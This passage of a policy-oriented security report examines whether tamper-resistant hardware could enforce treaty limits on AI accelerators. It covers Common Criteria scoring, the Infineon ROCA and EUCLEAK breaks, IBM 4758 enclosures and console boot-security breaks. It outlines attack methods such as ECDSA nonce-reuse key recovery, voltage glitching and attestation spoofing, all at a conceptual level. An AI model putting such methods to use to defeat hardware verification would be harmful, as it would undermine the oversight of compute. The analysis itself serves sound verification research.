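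Nvidia's description leaves the provider outside the boundary, which means only that customers need not trust the provider with their data. Nvidia does not claim that the rack would withstand a provider who opened it and fitted an interposer. Encrypting every bus does not prove that it would, since the memory buses in the 2025 attacks were encrypted too. An inspecting party would need to know whether Vera's memory encryption varies with each write and whether the processor detects old data. The published attacks were on Intel and AMD processors, so they do not show that Vera has the same weaknesses.

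*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of Nvidia's GPU protection, calls the technology a major step forward but finds that it leaves some information about the encrypted messages exposed. It also reports that Nvidia's proprietary components still make the system hard to examine, so a rival state would have difficulty assessing the protection for itself.

A rack also has many more chips to attest. A June talk on Nvidia's plans, listed in the programme of the CC Summit (2026), an industry conference, calls it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and network switches as one system. The attestation reports must show that every chip is genuine and that all are connected in the same rack. Otherwise, a host state could use the TEE.fail method to present the report of a GPU in another building.

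## Common Criteria attack ratings for smart cards and where the scale stops

Anyone who steals a bank card can take it to a laboratory, so smart-card makers must consider physical attacks, which Intel and AMD leave out of scope for server processors. Many smart-card chips are certified under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computing products. Evaluators score the attacks they find under published rules, so these certificates come closer than most evidence to a common measure of how much effort a chip can withstand.

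### Who evaluates and who certifies

The manufacturer first writes a security target, which defines the product under evaluation and the protection the manufacturer claims for it. An independent, accredited laboratory then attacks the product. A certification body, such as Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI, reviews the results and issues the certificate. If the manufacturer and the laboratory disagree about how hard an attack is, the certification body decides.

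The laboratory has help that an ordinary attacker lacks. It can read the source code (Roche 2024, *EUCLEAK*). The manufacturer may also supply samples whose secret keys the evaluators know, or "open samples", chips on which they can run their own test software and bypass some of the protections. The evaluators can search an open sample for a weak spot without triggering defences that would destroy the chip, then try the attack on the real product.

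In other respects the laboratory has less freedom than an attacker. According to *Implementation Attacks* (2024), a TU Graz lecture, evaluations assume a defined configuration and a certified factory, while attackers can use any available means, such as deceiving staff or compromising the factory.

AVA_VAN, the part of the evaluation that looks for exploitable weaknesses, has five levels. CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), a draft European standard, equates AVA_VAN.4 with moderate attack potential and AVA_VAN.5, the highest level, with high attack potential. The better-known EAL grades, such as EAL5+, combine the AVA_VAN level with other requirements.

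In the European Union, these evaluations now come under a common scheme, the EUCC. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) updated the scheme's technical documents in December 2025, including the scoring rules for smart cards. New evaluations have had to use version 2 of those rules since 29 December 2025, while evaluations already under way could keep the earlier version. The scheme has separate rules for "hardware devices with security boxes", such as payment terminals. An enclosure around an accelerator would probably come under those rules, and the root-of-trust chip inside it under the smart-card rules.

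A certificate covers only what the security target describes. CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025) warns manufacturers that an EUCC certificate may cover only part of a product, while the Cyber Resilience Act, a new EU law on digital products, applies to the whole product. Similarly, an accelerator board could carry a certified security chip even though nobody had evaluated the accelerator.

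### The points table

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the scoring rules in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The rules build on an earlier text based on evaluators' experience and input from the smart-card industry. The general Common Criteria method gives each attack one score, but the smart-card rules give it two, one for finding and demonstrating the attack (identification) and one for repeating it on another chip (exploitation). The exploitation score assumes that a different attacker repeats the attack from step-by-step instructions.

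In the table below, the first number is for finding the attack and the second for repeating it.

| Factor | Points for finding / repeating |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0/0 if public; 2/2 if restricted; 4/3 if sensitive; 6/5 if critical; 9/not practical if "critical+" |
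| Access to samples | under 10 chips 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | none 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |
| Open samples or known secrets | public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (finding only) |

The equipment categories depend mainly on purchase price. Standard equipment costs up to €10,000, specialised equipment up to €200,000, and bespoke equipment more than that. A focused ion beam counts as specialised if it is low-end and bespoke if it is high-end. "Restricted" knowledge is what the manufacturer shares under a non-disclosure agreement, and "critical+" knowledge is held by only a few individuals. A package that is hard to remove can add up to two points for finding an attack and four for repeating it, if the manufacturer has included the package in the evaluation.

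Evaluators add the two columns. A total of 0 to 15 earns no rating, 16 to 20 is Basic, 21 to 24 is Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 is Moderate, and 31 or more is High. The rating refers to the attackers the chip resists, so a chip passes at AVA_VAN.5 if every attack the laboratory finds scores at least 31. If any factor is "not practical", meaning the attack would be of no use to an attacker, the attack counts as High whatever its other points.

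### Scoring an ion-beam attack

Suppose a laboratory wants to read a private key stored in a security chip. Two specialists, one in reverse engineering and one in modifying chips, take three months and use 20 chips to work out which wires carry the key and how to reach them with an ion beam. They rely only on public information. A trained operator following their instructions can then extract the key from another chip in less than a day. This hypothetical attack is scored with ENISA's table.

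| Factor | Finding | Points | Repeating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | three months | 5 | under a day | 3 |
| Expertise | experts in two fields | 7 | one expert | 4 |
| Knowledge | public | 0 | public | 0 |
| Samples | 20 chips | 1 | one chip | 0 |
| Equipment | high-end ion beam | 5 | high-end ion beam | 6 |
| Open samples | none | 0 | not applicable | 0 |
| Total | | 18 | | 13 |

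The total is 31, so the chip passes at AVA_VAN.5. But the attack works, and after the first three months it takes only a day per chip. A host state could then get the keys of five accelerators within a week while the certificate remained valid.

A chip scores lower on this scale if a break can be reused. If every chip held the same master key, the attackers would need to extract it only once. Under ENISA's rules, repeating the attack would then add no points, so the total would fall to 18 and the chip would be rated only Basic. The chip would also fail if the specialists discovered, during their three months, that a brief voltage disturbance exposed the same key. A proficient attacker with standard equipment could then repeat the attack in under an hour, which would add 4 points for a total of 22.

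For a treaty, the separate entries are more useful than the total, because an inspecting party would want to know how long the attack takes per chip and how many chips the attacker ruins. The laboratory records these figures in its technical report. However, evaluators often estimate the figures for repeating an attack without carrying it out in full, so even this report may not contain measured figures per chip.

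### Everything above 31

The largest total the table allows is 76, before any extra points for the package. An attack that scores 31 puts the chip in the same band as one that scores 76. There is no AVA_VAN.6 for a manufacturer to aim at, and a certificate does not show whether a chip passed narrowly or easily.

Several factors in the table stop adding points well before an attacker reaches the time and money a state could spend. A first attack that takes two years instead of two months earns one more point, which evaluators may award only as an exception, when their measurements let them extrapolate the time. ENISA suggests that, where a general limit is needed, attacks that take longer than about three to five years be treated as not practical, because card issuers have normally replaced the cards by then. For equipment, a single ion beam costing €250,000 earns 5 points for finding an attack,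 and an entire failure-analysis laboratory earns at most 7.

Sample numbers have a limit too. If *n* is the number of chips the manufacturer expects to produce, finding an attack becomes "not practical" once it uses up

min(2,000, *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²))

chips. For repeating, the formula uses 500 and the cube of the logarithm. ENISA's example is a production run of 20,000, for which the limits are 1,025 and 248. For a run of a million chips, they would be 2,000 and 500. A criminal would struggle to collect 2,000 cards of one type without attracting attention. A state that makes its own chips, or has bought tens of thousands of accelerators, could sacrifice that many to develop one attack.

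Insider access changes the score most. The points for knowledge and open samples reflect how hard it is to get what the manufacturer keeps secret. Suppose the lowest-scoring attack on a chip scores 40, including 6 points for critical design information and 9 for critical open samples. A state that helped design the chip, or has an agent inside the company, already has both, so the same attack scores only 25 for that state, which is Moderate.

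Evaluators must even disregard the score they obtained for such an attack using open samples if the attack would be impractical without those samples, and the manufacturer both restricts their distribution and formally declares that ordinary users cannot reach the function involved. This rule makes sense for a bank card, but much less so when the suspected attacker may control the factory.

The designers of flexHEG want an open design so that every treaty party can examine the guarantee processor for back doors. Under ENISA's rules, knowledge of a fully public design adds no points to the rating, so the chip would have to reach 31 without the points that commercial manufacturers earn by keeping their designs secret. This test is stricter but probably fairer for a treaty, since a rival state may obtain a secret design anyway.

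Evaluators also have limited time to search for attacks. ENISA expects the tests of a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months, and says evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. A state team of 200 specialists working for three years would spend 7,200 person-months, 2,400 times as much. Source code and open samples make the laboratory's time more productive, though nobody has measured by how much. A pass therefore means a competent team with good access found no attack below 31 points in the time available.

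### Three breaks of Infineon products

Researchers have since broken several certified chips and their software. Three well-known cases involved Infineon, a German company and one of the largest makers of security chips.

In 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky presented the attack mentioned earlier, in which he used an ion beam to rewire an Infineon chip's protective mesh. He overcame a known type of defence with skill, time and an expensive instrument. The attack did not depend on a hidden mistake, so it is hard to say how many years the weakness went undetected. Attacks of this kind can score 31 or more, as the worked example did, and the certificate does not cover attacks that require that much effort. His success therefore does not show that evaluators made an error.

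The ROCA vulnerability, announced in October 2017, was a mathematical flaw in Infineon's software for generating RSA keys. An RSA private key depends on two secret prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. Infineon's software chose primes with a recognisable structure, which made them much easier to recover from the public key. *ROCA*, by CRoCS, the research group that discovered the flaw, says the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at EAL5+ and under FIPS 140-2, so it went unnoticed for at least about five years.

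The attack required only the public key. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) quotes the discoverers' estimate that breaking a 1,024-bit key would take less than three months on a single processor core. A 2,048-bit key would take about 141 CPU-years, or some 51 days on a thousand cores. If accelerators signed their reports with such keys, a host state could calculate the private keys without touching the enclosure, so no mesh or sensor would react.

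EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published in September 2024, is the most troubling of the three for anyone who relies on certificates. It affects ECDSA, a common method of signing messages. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh random number *k* and calculates

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*,

where *d* is the private key, *h* is a digest of the message, *N* is a fixed public number, and *r* comes from *k* and forms part of the signature. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation to find the private key:

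*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*.

Infineon's software calculated *k*⁻¹ with a method whose steps took slightly different times depending on the number being inverted. The differences were visible in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Infineon had disguised *k* by multiplying it by another random number, but that number was too short to hide *k*.

Roche first studied a smart card that let him load his own keys, then extracted a key from a YubiKey, a small device for signing in to online accounts. The extraction took a few minutes of measurements with the case open, then about 24 hours of computing. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. His oscilloscope added about €30,000, but he thinks a cheaper one would have been enough. The project took two years, with long pauses.

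The flaw had existed for 14 years. In that time, Infineon's chips and the vulnerable software went through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. By Roche's count, these covered only 19 chip models, so later evaluations probably reused some earlier work. Still, laboratories that could read the source code had many chances to notice a calculation whose duration depended on a secret.

An unofficial score suggests that they should have caught it. Finding the attack would earn 6 points for time, 5 for expertise, 3 for specialised equipment and 2 for the card with known keys. Repeating it would earn 4 for time, 2 for expertise and 4 for equipment, for a total of 26. If finding it took experts in several fields and repeating it took one expert, the total would rise to 30. Both totals are below the 31 points required at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level, which is supposed to exclude attacks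 like this.

Infineon may appear in all three cases partly because its chips are widely used and attract researchers. In 2021, NinjaLab extracted a signing key from a security chip made by NXP, an Infineon competitor, after about ten hours of access.

### Certificates for commercial risk

Defenders of the system can reply that a certificate is a judgement made at a particular date. Instruments get cheaper and methods spread, so a chip's score can fall even if the chip never changes. Under ENISA's rules, evaluators stop awarding points for the work of inventing a new type of attack once it has become established. Under the European Commission's 2025 amendments, a certification body that reassesses an old certificate because the threats have changed can confirm it, issue a new one with a later expiry date, or withdraw it and perhaps issue another with a different scope.

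Reassessment helps only if someone knows about the new attack. Infineon's chips also went through almost 30 rounds of certificate maintenance while the EUCLEAK flaw was present. Maintenance covers minor changes and does not require a new security evaluation, so its failure to catch the flaw is unsurprising. Infineon had a working fix by July 2024, but Roche notes that most chips already in use cannot receive it. Under a treaty, withdrawing a certificate would likewise leave the vulnerable chip in thousands of installed accelerators.

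The other reply is that the system is meant for commercial risk. Under the European Commission's original EUCC regulation, applicants choose an AVA_VAN level based on the risks of the product's intended use. By that standard, certificates can still be worthwhile after a serious break. Roche recommends continuing to use a vulnerable YubiKey rather than signing in without one, because it protects against online fraud and his attack requires physical access.

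An example from ENISA shows how much a chip's rating depends on its intended use. If each card has its own key, and the issuer blocks a card within days of its owner reporting it missing, an attack that takes a week is not practical, so the chip would be rated High against that attack. A host state would not report that it had taken one of its own accelerators to a laboratory. Unless inspectors noticed the absence, the stolen key would keep working and the same attack would be practical.

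A rival state would also have trouble checking the certificate. When Infineon offered Roche a chip with the corrected software, he declined to test it, explaining that he could not easily confirm the fix without the source code, and left that to the accredited laboratories. An inspecting party that received only a certificate would likewise have to trust a laboratory and a certification body that might answer to the other side. It could instead send its own evaluators, with the same access to source code and open samples as the laboratories, but they would then know how to attack the chips in their own country's data centres.

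## The record of hardware security modules

A hardware security module is a small computer that keeps cryptographic keys inside a protective enclosure and uses them on request without revealing them. It has more space and power for protecting its keys than a smart card, which has only a few square millimetres of silicon and no battery. Banks use modules to check PINs, and certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, use them to sign certificates. The best modules are the commercial products most similar to an enclosed accelerator, because their sensors run continuously and erase the keys if someone breaks in.

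### Inside the IBM 4758

The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes early modules as little more than microprocessors in metal boxes. Opening the lid cut the power, which erased the keys from memory. Attackers could drill through the lid instead, so manufacturers added light and tilt sensors, and later embedded the electronics in epoxy resin, a step known as potting. But an attacker who had a few minutes alone with the module could still scrape the resin away with a knife, attach a probe to the processor's bus and work out a key by watching a single bit of the passing data.

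IBM's 4758, a plug-in card for servers from the late 1990s, added a barrier that reacts to damage. A cutaway drawing by Weingart (1999), in *4758 PCI Cryptographic Adapter/Secure Processor*, shows, from the outside in, a metal shield, the potting, a tamper-detecting membrane, an inner cover and the card that holds the processor. The membrane is a urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag conducting patterns, a version of the meshes described earlier. The potting is chemically similar to the membrane, so anything that removes the potting is likely to damage the membrane too.

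The improved version of the 4758 that IBM (2000) described had a modest computer inside, with a 99 MHz processor and 32 kilobytes of battery-backed memory. The 4758 stored its keys in SRAM because SRAM can be erased quickly. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 1999) explains that a module under attack may not have enough energy to overwrite its memory, so the 4758 cut the memory's power and shorted the supply to ground.

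However, SRAM can keep its contents after losing power. Below about −20°C it may hold them for many minutes, X-rays can have a similar effect, and a value stored in one place for years can leave a lasting imprint. The 4758 therefore has temperature and radiation sensors. The card reduces false alarms by responding in stages. Weingart lists two thresholds for temperature and voltage. The card resets if a reading leaves the operating range and treats it as tampering if it reaches the range that could cause damage. Similarly, a low battery triggers a warning and a failed one triggers erasure.

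IBM describes the card as protected for life from the moment it leaves the factory vault. An IBM brochure warns that removing the batteries incorrectly erases the card and leaves it inoperable.

### What level 4 testing includes

FIPS 140-3 is the current version of the US standard mentioned earlier. Its four levels of physical security are, in outline:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components, with no special protection against tampering |
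| 2 | An opaque case or coating, with seals or other features that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; opening a cover or door erases the keys |
| 4 | A barrier that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys; circuits that react to abnormal temperature and voltage; protection against induced faults |

The 4758 was the first device to reach level 4 under FIPS 140-1, an earlier version of the standard. Smith and colleagues, who helped build it, report that the laboratory tried as many physical attacks as it could. It also tested the circuits that detect abnormal conditions. IBM had to supply a mathematical model of the software and a proof that the model was secure. The full documentation came to nearly 1,000 pages.

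The hardest question was how small a hole the module had to detect. Taken literally, level 4 allowed no undetected penetration, which no laboratory could test. IBM, the laboratory and the US standards agency NIST eventually negotiated a specification based on the best penetration methods of the time. Smith and colleagues wanted the next version of the standard to set a fixed limit and specify whether it applied to conducting or non-conducting drills. They also thought the gap between levels 3 and 4 was too wide, since potting alone could be enough for level 3, and proposed an intermediate level that would allow undetected holes 10 to 100 times larger than level 4 did.

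FIPS testing is demanding, but a host state would face fewer restrictions than the testing laboratory. The manufacturer hires the laboratory and helps define which attacks count, and the laboratory has to finish at some point. Common Criteria evaluators also have to finish, but they score the easiest attack they find. A FIPS result is only a pass or a fail, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to defeat another module after the first.

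A module's overall rating can also mislead, because it is the lowest rating the module earns in any category. NIST's *Certificate #121* gives one configuration of the 4758 an overall level of 3, although its physical security reached level 4. A treaty would need to specify the physical rating separately.

Even an overall level 4 rating does not cover every kind of attack. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for IBM's newer 4770, marks "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable. Under FIPS 140-2, the version of the standard used for that certificate, this category covered methods such as measuring a chip's power use. The certificate therefore doesn't show whether the 4770 resists such methods. It may well do so, and the older 4758 had solid aluminium shielding and a power-supply filter for that purpose. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a vendor's guide, says that the current standard adds testing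 against non-invasive attacks at the higher levels.

### Level 4 certificates in 2026

Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices in April 2025, sold by IBM and Private Machines. NIST had announced that it would accept modules certified under the older FIPS 140-2 standard until 21 September 2026 and then move them to a historical list. This applied to IBM's 4770 and 4769 and to Private Machines' ENFORCER R1. NIST's *Certificate #3164*, for IBM's older 4767, was already historical. US and Canadian agencies may keep using historical modules, but only in existing systems.

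Replacements have been slow. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 shows two versions of the 4770 still under review for FIPS 140-3. Private Machines had submitted a successor, the ENFORCER R2, which was awaiting review in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. In late November 2026, neither the *Modules In Process List* nor NIST's *IUT list*, which covers modules still in laboratories, included it. It may have passed or been withdrawn, or it may be one of the ten entries that NIST does not display.

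The old certificates lapsed because the standard changed, which is not evidence that the enclosures have become weaker. The delay is also widespread. In July, FedRAMP (2026), the US government's security programme for cloud services, reported 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratories. If a treaty required an active certificate, thousands of unchanged enclosures could fall out of compliance overnight, so the treaty would need its own rule for such transitions.

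### Breaks that bypassed the enclosure

Petrie and Aarne note that an older IBM coprocessor "was broken", citing the Cambridge project on the 4758. Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, members of Ross Anderson's security group at Cambridge, did extract a key from the card in 2001, but they did so through its programming interface, the set of commands it accepts from the server. The project described the 4758 as "pretty secure" physically and said that nobody knew of a physical attack on it.

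The card was running IBM's software for bank cash machines. Bond and Clayton used a series of valid commands that together made it export its strong keys in a form they could decrypt. They first had to find one DES key by trying possibilities on a programmable chip. DES is an old cipher with only 2^56 possible keys, and finding a particular one this way takes about 36 quadrillion guesses on average. But the card would generate many DES keys on request, and finding any one of them was enough. With *n* keys, the expected number of guesses falls to about 2^56/*n*, so 10,000 keys would reduce it to about 7 trillion.

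The attack needed an insider with permission to use certain commands, which a host state would have. It left the membrane intact and set off no sensor. The break was also reusable, because it would work on any card with the same software and permissions.

Level 4 testing was poorly suited to preventing it. IBM's mathematical proof covered the software that controls what the card loads and who may change it, but the flaw was in the banking application that ran on top of that software. Smith and colleagues had pointed out in 1999 that the standard had no rules for resisting software penetration comparable to those for hardware. They suggested that the highest level include a free-form attack on the software by an expert team.

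Ledger Donjon's 2019 attack, on a module from another manufacturer, also exploited software. The researchers found flaws in how the module's firmware handled commands, used those flaws to run their own code, and read out all the module's secrets. They could also install a back door that survived a firmware update.

A more recent weakness, the EUCLEAK flaw in Infineon's software, can be exploited through physical measurement. It also affected the YubiHSM 2, a thumbnail-sized module from the maker of the YubiKey, although Roche demonstrated the key extraction on a YubiKey. The YubiHSM 2 has no enclosure like the 4758's, so the case provides no evidence about level 4 barriers.

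The known physical breaks of the enclosure itself, such as scraping away resin, therefore come from simpler designs. The software breaks still matter for a treaty despite their age, because a guarantee processor would need commands for updating its rules, renewing licences and reporting on workloads, and each added command creates more ways for valid commands to combine unexpectedly.

### What the absence of a physical break shows

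Petrie and Aarne say that nobody has publicly broken the level 4 devices from IBM and Private Machines, but they consider it unclear how well the devices would withstand an attack by a state. The strength of this record as evidence depends on how many people have tried to break the devices and whether they would have disclosed a success.

Suppose *n* capable teams attack a module, each succeeds with probability *p*, and a successful team publishes with probability *s*. The chance of hearing nothing is then

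(1 − *ps*)^*n*.

If each attempt to break a module has a 30% chance of success (*p* = 0.3) and each success has a 50% chance of becoming public (*s* = 0.5), the probability of no publicly known break is 61% after three attempts and below 1% after 30. For an intelligence service, *s* is close to zero, so there would almost certainly be no publicly known break however often it succeeded.

Several facts suggest that *n* is small. Only a few level 4 products exist, and sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* describes a card for certain IBM mainframes, which few academic groups have to spare. The attacks through software show that researchers also had easier ways to get a publishable result. Petrie and Aarne add that neither manufacturer reveals much about its current protections. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the 4758, since IBM published a lot about its design.

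Experiments that record failed attacks would provide better evidence. A public challenge, like the one that produced several attacks on the RP2350 microcontroller, would be informative even if nobody won, as long as the organisers reported how many teams took part, how long they spent and how many modules they ruined. If well-equipped teams kept failing, that would suggest the modules are hard to break into.

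The organisers could test whether attackers had simply preferred to attack the software by giving some teams a module with almost all its commands disabled. For a treaty, the most useful variant would be to give teams the full design and many modules, then measure how the cost of each successful entry falls with practice.

No challenge of this kind could rule out an attack method that a state keeps secret. The treaty parties could each attack the same module in their own laboratories and agree to replace the design if anyone succeeded. But a party that found a way in would have a strong reason to report failure and save the method for later.

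### From a plug-in card to an accelerator

The IBM 4758 used a conventional PCI slot, which supplies at most 25 watts, so IBM could surround the electronics with resin and let the heat escape through it. Accelerator designers do not have that option, because a single Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat, 48 times the slot's limit.

Private Machines' products are a better guide to larger enclosures. HashiCorp's partner listing, *Private Machines*, gives the vendor's claim that the ENFORCER SRX1 is the first level 4 certified server ready for cloud use. NIST's *Certificate #3932* describes the related R1 as having a level 4 enclosure. The hardware versions listed in sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1* appear to be named after compact Supermicro server boards, whose processors use roughly 110 watts or less. A level 4 barrier can evidently surround a small server, but a server with eight B200s would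 have to shed about 9,600 watts of heat from the accelerators alone.

The economics differ too. Modules commonly cost thousands of dollars or more, and customers buy them for protection, whereas AI developers buy accelerators for computation. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept an added cost of 5% to satisfy regulations. For a $30,000 accelerator, that is $1,500, which would have to cover both the guarantee processor and the enclosure.

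Most modules also sit in a guarded room, and their owners want the protection to work. A bank's locks, cameras and staff help defend the enclosure against thieves and dishonest employees, but under a treaty the guards would work for the suspected attacker.

Postage meters, which contain certified security modules, are a partial exception. The user holds the meter and would benefit from making it record less postage, much as a host state would benefit from making an accelerator record fewer operations. But a cheating company could gain only free postage, which would not cover the cost of a semiconductor laboratory.

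Finally, erasing a module's keys removes nearly everything an attacker wants. The 4758's processor was an ordinary part anyone could buy, so IBM had no reason to destroy it. An accelerator would still be worth stealing without its keys. Even an enclosure as good as the 4758's would therefore need one of the destructive responses described earlier to enforce a promise about how the chip will be used.

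## How long consoles, phones and payment terminals held out

Consoles, phones and payment terminals give some evidence of how long a protection lasts once many people want to defeat it. Few researchers have ever handled a level 4 security module, but anyone can buy a games console. Some owners want to run pirated games or home-made software, and the manufacturer has to stop them with hardware that sits in their homes for years. Thieves and police laboratories attack locked phones, and dishonest shop staff can attack payment terminals. Spare units of these products are cheap enough for attackers to ruin while practising.

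The table shows the first public break of each device's boot protection, the checks that control which software may start. These checks are the closest equivalent to a treaty chip's root of trust.

| Device | Released | First serious break | Years | Route | Repeatable on other units? | Patchable on units already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | Nov 2001 | May 2002 | 0.5 | Exposed wiring | Yes, same key in all | No |
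| Xbox 360 | Nov 2005 | Aug 2011 | 5.8 | Glitch | Yes, with an added chip | Only partly |
| PlayStation 3 | Nov 2006 | Dec 2010 | 4.1 | Error in digital signatures | Yes | Only partly |
| iPhone 4S | Oct 2011 | Sept 2019 | 7.9 | Flaw in boot code | Yes, by cable | No |
| Xbox One | Nov 2013 | March 2026 | 12.3 | Two voltage glitches | Original model, with many attempts | No |
| Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 1.1 | Flaw in boot code | Yes, without modification | No |
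| iPhone X | Nov 2017 | Sept 2019 | 1.9 | Flaw in boot code | Yes, by cable | No |
| PlayStation 5 | Nov 2020 | Dec 2025 (reported key leak) | 5.1 | Not public | Keys alone do not open a console | No |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | None by July 2026 | over 1 | – | – | – |

The times would be shorter if the table counted every serious software flaw. Hackers took control of the Xbox 360's most privileged software in early 2007 and reached the PlayStation 5's kernel, the core of its operating system, in 2022. Both breaks came within two years of launch, and the manufacturers patched the flaws. Of the six older consoles, four kept their boot protection for more than three years, roughly the working life of an accelerator. Only the PlayStation 3 and Xbox One went that long without a public break of their core software.

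### Cheap ways into early consoles

Microsoft hid the original Xbox's startup code and decryption key in a 512-byte block inside one of the console's chips. It also left a decoy in ordinary memory, which confused early investigators. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, then a student at MIT, considered opening the chip but rejected the idea as difficult and expensive, because it would have taken an electron microscope and a laboratory able to strip the chip layer by layer (Huang 2002, *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*).

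The processor had to fetch the hidden code from the other chip, and the code crossed the circuit board unencrypted. Microsoft had relied on the connection's speed to protect the code. Huang tapped the connection with a programmable chip left over from his thesis work and a custom board that cost $33 to make. A commercial analyser for the same kind of connection cost more than $25,000. He could not tell where in the captured code the 128-bit key was, but a 512-byte block has only 497 possible positions for it, so a computer could try them all.

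Every Xbox held the same key, which the cipher used for both encrypting and decrypting, so anyone with Huang's result could prepare software that any console of that version would accept. He recommended digital signatures instead, because a console that only checks signatures doesn't need to contain the secret key used to make them.

The PlayStation 3 did use digital signatures, but Sony made a mistake in producing them. It used ECDSA, the method involved in the EUCLEAK case, but repeated the random number *k* that should be new for every signature. For two messages with digests *h*₁ and *h*₂ and signatures *s*₁ and *s*₂, subtracting one signature equation from the other gives

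*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)(*s*₁ − *s*₂)⁻¹ mod *N*.

Anyone who knows *k* can compute the private signing key from the earlier formula. A group called fail0verflow presented this result in December 2010. The private key was never inside the consoles, so no enclosure around them could have protected it.

Nintendo's Switch had a flaw in the boot code of its Nvidia processor that attackers could exploit through the USB port. In *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, the group fail0verflow describes the result as universal code execution with no modification to the console, and says the flaw was so obvious that several people had found it independently. Nintendo could correct the boot code only in newly made chips.

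Attackers bypassed the Xbox 360's boot security by glitching its processor. An added chip disturbed the processor as it checked the next piece of software, and restarted the console until the check wrongly passed. Many attempts failed, but the owner only had to wait a short time.

### The Xbox One's twelve years

Microsoft designed the Xbox One to resist such attacks. The abstract for *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a talk by the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen at the RE//verse conference, describes software layers that Microsoft protected separately and could replace. If hackers broke one version, its keys would not let them decrypt or run later ones. The only code Microsoft could not replace was the first boot code, which was fixed in the silicon.

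That code had only about 19 KB of executable instructions, so Microsoft could review it closely. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, the chip also detected errors in the instructions it read, blocked the usual test ports, separated regions of memory, and inserted random delays to make glitches harder to time.

Gaasedelen's attack, called Bliss, used two voltage glitches during one startup. The first stopped the chip from switching on its memory protection, and the second made the processor jump to data he controlled. He could not see the boot code running, so he inferred its progress from signs such as power use. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) notes that he developed new hardware tools for this.

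Each glitch worked about once in 100 attempts, so both worked together about once in 10,000. Finding suitable settings took millions of attempts. Assuming one restart per second for illustration, a million attempts would take less than 12 days. With those settings, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success within 6,900 attempts, or about two hours, and a 95% chance within 30,000, or just over eight hours.

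An attack's low success rate is therefore a weak defence when the device allows unlimited attempts. If an accelerator had the same weakness and restarted as quickly, fifty benches would need about 23 days to compromise 10,000 of them, provided the same glitch settings worked on every unit. A limit of 100 failed starts would reduce the chance of success on each accelerator to about 1%, but the chip would have to enforce that limit before the glitches took effect.

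TechSpot calls Bliss the first public, reproducible break of the Xbox One's hardware protections. A software exploit had reached part of the system in 2024, but it left the boot code intact and Microsoft patched the flaw. Bliss gives the attacker control before the console checks any signatures, and Microsoft cannot patch it because the flaw is in the silicon. So far, the attack applies only to the original 2013 model, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as impractical for widespread use.

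The Xbox One held out for twelve years partly because it was well engineered, but also because attackers had less reason to break into it. OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever"* notes its weak sales, and TweakTown reports that many players preferred the PlayStation 4. From 2016, Microsoft let owners run home-made software in an official developer mode, which removed a common reason for breaking in. It also released many of its games for Windows, where they were easier to pirate.

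Nobody has recorded how many hours skilled people spent on the console, so these causes can't be separated. A small, carefully reviewed boot system can survive years of public access, but there is no evidence that this one would have lasted twelve years against a salaried team.

### The PlayStation 5 leak and the Switch 2

On 31 December 2025, members of the PlayStation hacking community began discussing a leak of the PlayStation 5's boot keys, according to IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak*. TechSpot traces the leak to two well-known members of that community, one who posted about the keys and another who supported the claim. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* was more cautious and discussed what would follow if the keys were valid.

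If they are, hackers can decrypt Sony's boot software and search it for flaws. Sony can change the keys only in new chips. Outlook Respawn compares the leak to the PlayStation 3 case, but that error revealed a key that could sign new software, whereas the keys reported from the PlayStation 5 decrypt or check software that Sony has already signed. An attacker still needs another flaw to run other software on the console.

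The leak may also have come long after the first extraction. In November 2021, a year after the console's launch, fail0verflow announced that it had obtained all of the PlayStation 5's symmetric root keys through software, but did not publish them. It is unknown whether the leaked keys came from the same work. If they did, the table overstates the survival time by about four years.

The Switch 2 has resisted hacking better than its predecessor so far. A developer ran his own code on it the day after its launch in June 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch* reports that this gave no access to the kernel. Notebookcheck's *Switch 2* describes a July 2026 exploit that works on every version of the system software. It too is confined to the restricted area in which an app runs, so it does not allow piracy or full control.

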